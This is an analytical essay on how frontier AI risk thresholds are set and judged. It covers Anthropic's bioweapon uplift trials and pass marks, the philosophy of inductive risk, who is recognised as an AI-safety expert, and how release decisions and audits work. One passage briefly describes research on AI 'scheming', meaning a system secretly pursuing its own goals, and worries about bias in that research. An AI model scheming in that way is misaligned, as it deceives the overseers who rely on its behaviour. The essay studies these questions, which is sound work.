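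Other scores in the same system card depend on similar judgements. On a set of questions about unusual biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when counting the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic used the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which answers were right. For a set of long virology tasks, it reported the model's best of five attempts. Either method can be reasonable, depending on how well the imagined attacker can recognise a good answer.

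Anthropic set the thresholds for the uplift trial using its own threat analysis. It judged that real-world uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. To be cautious, it applied similar thresholds to the trial.

The uplift figure depends heavily on the choice of control group. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the assisted group would have produced an uplift of 4×, and no model could have reached the 5× mark. Reaching the 2.8× mark required a score of 70%, seven points above what the Opus 4 group achieved. The trial was too small to place Opus 4 firmly on either side of that mark. In a control group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would have lowered the control average to 22% and raised the uplift to 2.86×.

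Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out the higher level of danger. It released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which requires stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model, and kept the ordinary protections for Sonnet 4. Besides the trial, Anthropic had evidence from biosecurity specialists at Deloitte, who had questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process.

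A score below the "acceptable" mark led to stricter safeguards because of a rule that Anthropic had adopted earlier. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company must apply the higher standard unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, so it judged the remaining risk using a probabilistic model as well as the trial.

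### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the problem behind that rule inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Scientists should demand much more evidence about the drug because a mistake could kill people, and that is an ethical judgment.

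Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before testing the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously put the problem that way. The same can be asked about the hypothesis that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly accepted it, people could misuse a dangerous model that had only ordinary protections. If Anthropic wrongly rejected it, the company would spend money on unnecessary safeguards and frustrate some legitimate users.

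In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument from the final verdict to the work that produces the evidence. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers but counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were ambiguous. Counting every doubtful slide as a tumour raises the risk of a false alarm, while counting none raises the risk of missing a real danger. Deloitte's graders face the same problem when a plan describes a step vaguely. Whether they give it credit affects the uplift figure, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell how the graders treated doubtful cases.

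To illustrate the trade-off, suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. Measured uplift averages 2.0× for the safe models and 3.5× for the dangerous ones. Results in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the two groups overlap. Any model above the threshold gets stricter safeguards.

| Pass mark | Safe models restricted | Dangerous models missed |
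|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 278 of 900 | 2 of 100 |
| 2.8× | 82 of 900 | 12 of 100 |
| 3.3× | 14 of 900 | 37 of 100 |

Lowering the mark from 2.8× to 2.3× catches 10 more dangerous models and restricts 196 more safe ones. That is worth doing if missing a dangerous model is more than about 20 times as bad as restricting a safe one. Raising the mark to 3.3× leaves 68 more safe models unrestricted but misses 25 more dangerous ones, which makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is less than about three times as bad as restricting a safe one. The test is equally accurate in every row, so the choice of mark depends on how much worse one error is than the other, which statisticians cannot calculate.

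The choice of pass mark matters just as much in real evaluations. For the long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the dangerous level and scores above 80% as evidence that the model had reached it. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and 63.5% on the other, so it would have counted as reaching the dangerous level on both if the only pass mark had been 50%, but on neither if it had been 80%. Anthropic left it between the two marks, looked at other evidence and decided against stricter safeguards.

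Anthropic made the trade-off more openly with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model at launch. It expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months. In August it updated the filter, and the number of diverted biology questions fell by about 85% in its tests.

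Some of that improvement came from technical skill, as Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it to recognise harmless questions. A better filter can reduce false alarms without missing more dangerous questions, whereas loosening an unchanged filter reduces false alarms by letting more dangerous questions through. Anthropic reported only that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. It gave no comparable figure for missed dangers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update let more through. The filter still blocks professional biology research and drug development, although organisations doing biomedical research can apply for a version with looser safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

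### Reporting the evidence and leaving the decision to others

If Rudner is right, specialists make value judgements on the public's behalf whenever they announce a result. One way to avoid this is to stop announcing verdicts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, which other people can use in their own decisions. The same hypothesis may bear on many decisions in which mistakes have different consequences, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists who are unsure can instead hedge their findings until the hedged claims are beyond reasonable doubt. For example, they can be nearly certain that a drug "may be harmful" even when they are unsure whether it is.

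Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which also requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Defenders of Jeffrey can reply that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a further hypothesis about it. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, denies that Rudner's paper establishes its conclusion. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in the argument but tries to repair it by distinguishing private from public decisions. A scientist's private belief can stay vague, but advice to a government must take a definite form, and the choice of form can make one kind of mistake more likely.

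The phrase "we cannot rule out", which Anthropic used for Opus 4 and OpenAI used for Astra, is a good test of Betz's version. It is easy to defend as fact, because failing a test never proves that a model lacks an ability. But for the same reason it would be true of nearly every capable model, so it is informative only if evaluators reserve it for some of them. Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.53×. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4, at 1.70×, did not meet the higher level, though both models were below the 2.8× mark. Anthropic stopped being confident enough to rule out the higher level somewhere between those two results, and choosing that point is the kind of judgement Rudner described.

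Under Anthropic's rule, failing to rule out the higher level is enough to require stricter safeguards, so the specialists' choice of wording largely determines the response. A legislature could instead write the rule and define how confident specialists must be before they declare a model safe. The specialists would still have to interpret the evidence, but they would have less freedom to decide whether to risk unnecessary safeguards or inadequate ones.

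Specialists would leave more of the decision to others if they reported a probability. Suppose that wrongly treating a model as safe is R times as bad as restricting it unnecessarily, and that p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting it is the better choice when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which means p is greater than 1 ÷ (R + 1). If R is 19, restricting is better when p is above 5%. If R is 999, it is better when p is above 0.1%. Specialists could report p and let a public body choose R. "We cannot rule out" could mean 1% or 40%, so it would be of little use to that body.

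Jeffrey's proposal works less well earlier in the process. A probability of 5% still depends on the choice of threat, task and comparison group, and a decision-maker cannot easily undo those choices. Publishing them helps. Anthropic published its scores and pass marks, so a reader who would have preferred a limit of 2.5× can see that Opus 4 exceeded it. But the public cannot check every result, because the company withheld some sensitive thresholds and results for biological and other weapons, though it shared the complete assessment with its outside testing partners.

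### From pass marks to overall judgement

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as if they had passed the level it could not rule out for Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, calls this level CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons. The open question was whether the model had reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

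Specialists in chemical and biological defence worked with the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model 3, comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it 0, so the chemists' median was 3 and their average was 2. An evaluator most worried about highly skilled attackers might use the highest rating, because it shows what someone who knows how to use the model can get from it.

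In another exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease with the model's help. Teams with relevant specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results suggest that the model can replace some expertise, though a plan to defend a crop is another stand-in for the real threat.

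Mythos 5.1 also scored high on automated tests, with 0.81 and 0.87 on the long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark. On a biological design task, Anthropic compared it with 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The company had set one mark at the group's 75th percentile and another at its best individual result, and the model exceeded the first. Deciding which human a model must beat before its ability counts as notable is another way of choosing a pass mark.

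Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. It regards the automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" and gave great weight to the human testers' reports that the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and gave overconfident estimates that took expertise to correct. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about its conclusion and applied the same expanded safeguards that it had introduced for Mythos 5, so the yes-or-no threshold no longer determines the whole response. It had called the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for that model's predecessors.

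*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it objects that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not gotten the model's best performance on the design task, and they estimated that the human participants in that task had 2 to 10 times more resources. Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although outside evaluators had examined other risks.

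The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made a related complaint about the next model in November. He agreed that it had not reached CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. In 2025, anyone could compare an uplift of 2.53× with a limit of 2.8×, but people outside the company cannot check a verdict that depends on how experts weigh a model's lack of original ideas.

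Simple test scores have become less useful, partly because models now do so well on the tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found in 2025 that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. Expert judgement can pick up weaknesses that such tests miss, but it also gives the people who make the final decision more discretion over what counts. These people can change the threshold too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the year's changes to the company's policy.

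### Which disciplines take part

An evaluation for biological weapons draws on several disciplines. Machine learning engineers know how to get a model to perform at its best, while biologists can tell whether a plan would work. Security specialists know more about likely attackers, and statisticians can explain how little a trial with 8 to 10 people in each group can prove. None of them can do the whole job alone. In tests of Mythos 5.1, for example, people who knew the subject caught errors that others carried forward.

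Anthropic has drawn on a different kind of expertise to judge whether its models can automate AI research. For Opus 4, a few members of its technical staff each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. All agreed that it could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. They were well placed to know, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic thus treated people who do a job as authorities on whether a machine can do it. Nurses and teachers have no similar role in any catastrophic-risk threshold in the 2025 or 2026 card.

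These professions would add little to the grading of a weapons plan. They have more to offer when evaluators weigh false alarms, because a doctor may know better than a biosecurity specialist what happens when a model refuses a clinical question. Anthropic consulted what it called a diverse range of experts inside and outside the company when it revised Fable 5's biology filter, but did not name their professions. The 2026 system card also reports tests on mental health, child safety and healthcare, where professional knowledge is clearly relevant. These tests appear outside the chapter on catastrophic-risk thresholds.

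Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, propose giving professionals a much larger role. Their organisation, Forum AI, interviews senior people in fields such as healthcare, defence and finance about how they judge a model's answers. It turns their reasoning into written standards, has other experts apply these to examples, and then builds an automated judge to reproduce the experts' ratings. The team is describing its own product, and has so far validated the method only on AI news reporting. When two experts applied the neutrality standards to new examples, their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

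A senior expert normally settles a disputed example, and if disputes persist, the team rewrites the unclear standard. But Goldfarb and colleagues accept that reasonable experts sometimes disagree deeply even when the standard is clear. They then refer the case to a larger group of experts, who decide by majority vote if they still cannot agree. Voting is a common way to settle a question that knowledge alone has not settled, and here only experts the organisers have selected can vote.

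## Who is recognised as an expert on AI risk

Nobody licenses people to judge whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe, whereas surgeons and airline pilots need a licence that anyone can check. People are recognised as experts on AI risk because others in the field train, fund or hire them, let them test unreleased models, or ask for their advice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that researchers do not agree on which topics belong to AI safety, even as the field's leaders gain influence with policymakers. Whoever selects the experts can therefore affect which dangers a government hears about.

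### Routes into the field

Many newcomers start on a training programme such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Researchers also build a reputation by posting on LessWrong, a forum that many of them read. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Its moderators do not consider a job in AI alignment sufficient for membership.

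The money comes largely from donors with ties to effective altruism. The most prominent, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. A small group of such donors also funds two training programmes, MATS and ARENA. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the article, so the article criticises a network that includes its own publisher.

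AI companies control access to the most capable models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on these models, although some employees report having little more access than academics. Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through drafts for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people took on. The account is anonymous and concerns one company, but an outsider could not detect this kind of pressure by reading the published papers.

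People move between these organisations. METR, which introduced the idea behind frontier safety frameworks, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and went on to lead safety work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these overlapping loyalties in good faith. The overlap also saves time in hiring, since organisations can skip much of the vetting for candidates they already know, but it puts capable strangers at a disadvantage.

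### Recruitment into government

A government can give official roles to people already recognised as experts within the field. In September 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce said in its first progress report that it was "hiring technical AI experts into government at start-up speed". It had an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security, and it asked "leading technical organisations" to help. Vallor and Luger objected on the Edinburgh Futures Institute's website that the government was looking for only one kind of knowledge. They pointed out that mixed teams, including social scientists, philosophers, designers and civil society groups, had developed many of the best AI safety tools, such as algorithmic audits and an adapted form of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

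The Taskforce had good reason to hire engineers, because a government that cannot test models has to trust the companies' results. The government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute now tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and studies how well their safeguards work.

The institute also helped gather expert opinion for other governments. Its staff formed the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) with colleagues from Mila, a Canadian research institute. That edition's industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also lists 19 civil society reviewers, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Royal Society and the Mozilla Foundation. Most of the 19 are research institutes, think tanks or professional bodies. None is a trade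 union, so organised labour did not have the limited influence that comes from reviewing a draft.

The same expert can also receive several official appointments. In October 2024, the European Commission chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). Bengio's scientific standing is not in dispute, but he helped lead the work on two of the field's most influential documents, so they are less independent of each other than they may appear.

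Physicists had a similar argument in 2000 about whether collider experiments could cause a global catastrophe. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objected that the limit of acceptable risk depended on the personal criteria of the scientists the facilities' managers chose to consult. Those scientists understood the physics, but they were not specialists in risk analysis or public policy, and such specialists might have used different criteria. An AI company that asks machine learning engineers how much danger is tolerable makes the same mistake, since their training covers only part of the question.

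### The "AI safety epistemic community"

The fullest account of how the field produces its experts comes from Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who published it in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed presented the work in progress at CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy. They call the field an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They trace how interest in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several groups together, and then examine four sites where the community forms its members and its ideas:

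- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of how AI will develop
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

They illustrate the result with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and keeps reading the community's safety papers in the evenings. By then, the same set of ideas has guided the student's education, career and sense of which problems matter. Money helped the community expand. In 2022 the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed within a year, when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

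Ahmed and colleagues show convincingly that the AI safety community has its own institutions and that its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can spread its ideas. Their evidence is descriptive. They chose not to study parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in any depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is unusually closed. Economists and physicists also have favoured career paths, shared assumptions and prizes. The study also does not test whether the community's claims about AI are true.

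*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, interprets similar facts more favourably. It describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and resources. Researchers with mixed credentials connect these sectors, and job advertisements show organisations trying to describe suitable candidates for work that remains hard to define. The paper also examines how experiments make speculative dangers tangible, for example through an existence proof, which shows that a model can behave in a feared way at least once. Researchers who can build such demonstrations can show them to ministers, so the skill has political as well as scientific value.

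People who work on AI ethics have felt pressure to offer the same kind of evidence. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on interviews with 75 researchers, developers, artists, activists and others. As outsiders attacked AI ethics as an obstacle to progress, some practitioners turned to scholarly authority, automation and numbers to get their concerns taken seriously. People may give little weight to a worker's accurate complaint until someone with a doctorate has measured the problem.

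### How separate safety and ethics research are

Critics believe AI safety is a closed field, which would mean that its researchers seldom work with people who study bias, discrimination and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found and sorted the papers with keywords and a language model, then mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

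The separation is real but less complete than that figure suggests. About half the authors in the network (51.0%) had used both safety and ethics terms in their work. Roytburg and Miller describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the ordinary shape of academic networks, in which a few people write with many others. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors were within five steps of each other, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels made no difference.

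Researchers can read each other's work without writing together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers dealt with the other field. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and they checked a sample by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 papers built a real connection between the fields, and 32 mainly attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

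The term "disengaged" is harsher than the category it describes, which includes papers that cite the other field in passing and technical papers that have no reason to mention it. For example, a method for making image recognition work on blurred photographs can be useful even if the paper doesn't discuss discrimination. The two fields also share several problems, including how to explain a model's decisions, build reliable benchmarks and learn what people value.

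The difference in methods matters more for public voice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that participatory methods, in which researchers work with the people a system affects, were almost entirely absent from the safety papers. Some safety researchers do ask stakeholders what a system must do to be safe. But someone learning the field from these papers would see few examples of affected people helping to frame a research problem. Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

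An earlier review by the same two researchers, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), is evidence against the view that the field is narrow. They analysed 383 papers, mainly peer-reviewed and published up to November 2023, and sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that can make a system fail. Papers that directly discussed existential risk fell within the smallest group. They conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering safety, and warn that equating it with existential risk drives away people who could contribute.

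The review's search terms explain part of the result. The search covered AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", which brought in research on robust classifiers whether or not anyone in the safety community would consider it safety research. It also left out the forums and most of the preprints and company reports in which that community publishes. So the review does not contradict Ahmed and colleagues. Thousands of engineers may work on making AI reliable while a much smaller group, with a distinctive set of concerns, advises governments on catastrophe. But the review shows that governments could draw on more experts than their usual advisers.

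### What a broad panel of experts fears

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on that larger pool. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things such as democracy and human rights. If companies and governments add no new safeguards, the experts expect these five risks to be the most severe.

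| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are too close for their order to mean much. The mix of risks is more informative, because frontier safety frameworks mostly cover dangerous capabilities and weapons, while the companies' critics have long worried about concentration of power and false information. Even assuming practical, affordable safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11% and from environmental harm at 12%, about the same as from weapons and cyberattacks. They also show little sign of agreeing on one main concern. When all the experts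 chose their top three from the full list, only 26.8% included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

The probabilities deserve less trust than the range of concerns. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of people judging each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Someone who has spent years studying a danger may well rate it higher than an outsider would. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried about it.

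Of the 227 experts on the panel who gave an employer, nine (4.0%) worked at frontier AI companies, which complicates the charge that AI companies dominate expert opinion. But 54 worked at research organisations outside universities, and some of them could have recently left those companies.

The panel was less varied in other respects. Men made up 68.4% of the experts who gave their gender, and women 26.4%. Among the 211 who gave a region, only three were in Latin America and the Caribbean and two in Africa. To qualify, a person needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI laboratory, university or policy institute, or three substantial contributions to research. A warehouse worker with ten years' experience of algorithmic management would not normally have met either test. The experts rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable to AI risks,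 but few of those people could join the panel under the study's definition of expertise.

### Whose values the field began with

A panel may agree about the facts and still disagree about which futures are worth protecting. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the study of existential risk grew out of one unusual answer to that question. They wrote as insiders, at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge devoted to humanity's future and existential risk. They call the field's original and most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs:

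- **Transhumanism:** there is value in developing beyond our present biology, for example through much longer lives or greater intelligence.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

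These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Under the original definition, existential risk includes failing to reach "technological maturity". A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this absurd. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They note that the field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and depends heavily on very rich donors. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI.

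Cremer and Kemp argue that the field deliberately seeks influence and has found it, anticipating the objection that scholars only explore ideas and leave decisions to others. The field's ideas had already appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General and a speech by the British prime minister, and a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was passing the field's advice to the British government. The Centre was later among the civil society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*.

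Defenders can also say that the field does not depend on a single moral theory, since some of its scholars have proposed weighing several theories by how likely each is to be correct. Cremer and Kemp reply that total utilitarianism still tends to win when the future population is large. Suppose that 10^16 people could live in the future, a low estimate that they cite, and that someone gives total utilitarianism a 1% chance of being right. Multiplying the two gives 10^14 lives, about 12,000 times the number of people alive today. If the method adds up stakes in this way, a theory that is almost certainly wrong can outweigh all the others.

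The best answer to Cremer and Kemp is that people can fear a catastrophe without holding these beliefs. A pandemic that killed millions would be terrible on almost any moral view, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. The thresholds in today's frontier safety frameworks mostly concern harms to people who are alive now or soon will be. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to early theories of existential risk than to a test for biological weapons.

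Beliefs about technological progress still matter when protection against AI risk would mean slowing or giving up some of that progress. Cremer and Kemp complain that a leading book in the field, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, named AI as the biggest existential risk of the next century but recommended research into safe general AI, without calling for its development to be delayed, stopped or democratically controlled. Someone who does not believe that humanity must reach technological maturity has less reason to accept the risk of continuing development. The field's recommendations have become more varied since then. Roytburg and Miller note broad support in both AI safety and AI ethics for the 2023 call to pause AI research. When Cremer and Kemp republished their paper in the 2024 collection *An Anthology of Global Risk*, they kept their criticism that the techno-utopian approach does not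 represent most people's values.

### Insularity and error

None of this shows that the specialists are mistaken. Cremer and Kemp say plainly that how representative a view is has no bearing on whether it is right. According to Krueger, most academics dismissed worries about AI alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Yet in 2023 METR proposed tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and three years later OpenAI concluded that one of its models had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A small and unusual group had prepared for something that many better-established researchers had ignored. Only a record of tested forecasts could establish whether the group's other predictions are correct.

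Insularity reduces the weight of agreement among experts. If eleven experts each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and reach their answers independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the group will be right only 70% of the time, so its unanimous verdict is no better evidence than one person's opinion. A government that consults eleven people with the same training, funders and reading list may mistake the equivalent of two or three independent opinions for eleven.

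In a paper that Transformer quotes, some researchers compare work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with studies of ape language 50 years ago, when confirmation bias led scientists astray. They worry that the same few people write much of this work, already expect very powerful AI soon, and may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They take the danger seriously and want stricter experiments. Other researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep reinventing methods that specialists in language processing already have.

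The usual remedy is peer review by strangers, but it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewers in computer science are also overworked, and some now have a chatbot do the review. Before acting on the result of an important experiment, a government could get some of the benefit of peer review faster by paying a team with no ties to the original researchers to repeat the experiment.

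Repeating an experiment can expose a factual error but not correct a narrow set of values. Even if a second team confirms that a model can help design a pathogen, a patient waiting for a new medicine may have the facts about AI right and still disagree with every specialist about whether to withhold the model.

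## How expert findings become decisions, and who has the last word

The specialists report their findings, and a company executive, rather than the specialists or the patient, decides whether to withhold the model. The executive's freedom to decide depends on the company's own rules and on several arrangements that governments and companies have made since 2024.

### From the test result to the release decision

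OpenAI described its procedure in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*.

1. The staff who evaluate a model report on its capabilities and, if it has reached a threshold, on the safeguards.
2. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI employees reviews the reports and recommends what to do.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation. This person also decides whether to release the model and accepts any risk that remains.
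4. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The advisory group can object, but it has no veto. The board can overrule the chief executive and demand information, although outside directors may not know what to ask for unless someone tells them about a disagreement. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who makes sure the company follows its policy.

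Most companies describe much less than this. In December 2025 the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most frameworks did not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which separate staff check whether colleagues follow the rules.

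These scores measure what companies have written down. A company may follow strict procedures it hasn't published, or ignore ones it has. Siméon Campos, the lead author of the grading scheme SaferAI used, was also on the scoring team. A comparison between companies is harder to dismiss. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Companies may need better science to estimate the risk from a new model, but they can already specify who makes the decision.

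Many companies also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so even if specialists find that a model has crossed a threshold, no one is obliged to stop. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment.

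### What outsiders see

The public usually learns about an evaluation from the company's own report. Most outside assessments rely on public information and products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. When a company gives outsiders deeper access, it is normally under a private contract, and the company can substantially influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the published results soften or omit a bad finding.

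Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have secure access to confidential material, including the inner workings of models, records of how executives made safety decisions, and interviews with staff. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a frontier developer. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards. Several contributors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work if companies adopted the plan.

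Access to the records would let an auditor discover that executives had overruled their own safety staff, which no test of a model can reveal. But the public might not find out, because Brundage and colleagues would give the full report only to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. There is good reason to limit access, since a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But outsiders could not tell whether a redaction was made to protect the public or the company.

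An audit also does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Auditors would compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices, so the result would depend heavily on who set those standards.

### Europe's code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice tells developers how they can comply with the AI Act. When drafting began in September 2024, the European Commission let nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere take part. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, led four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment, then the final version in July 2025. The Commission and a board of member state representatives then endorsed it.

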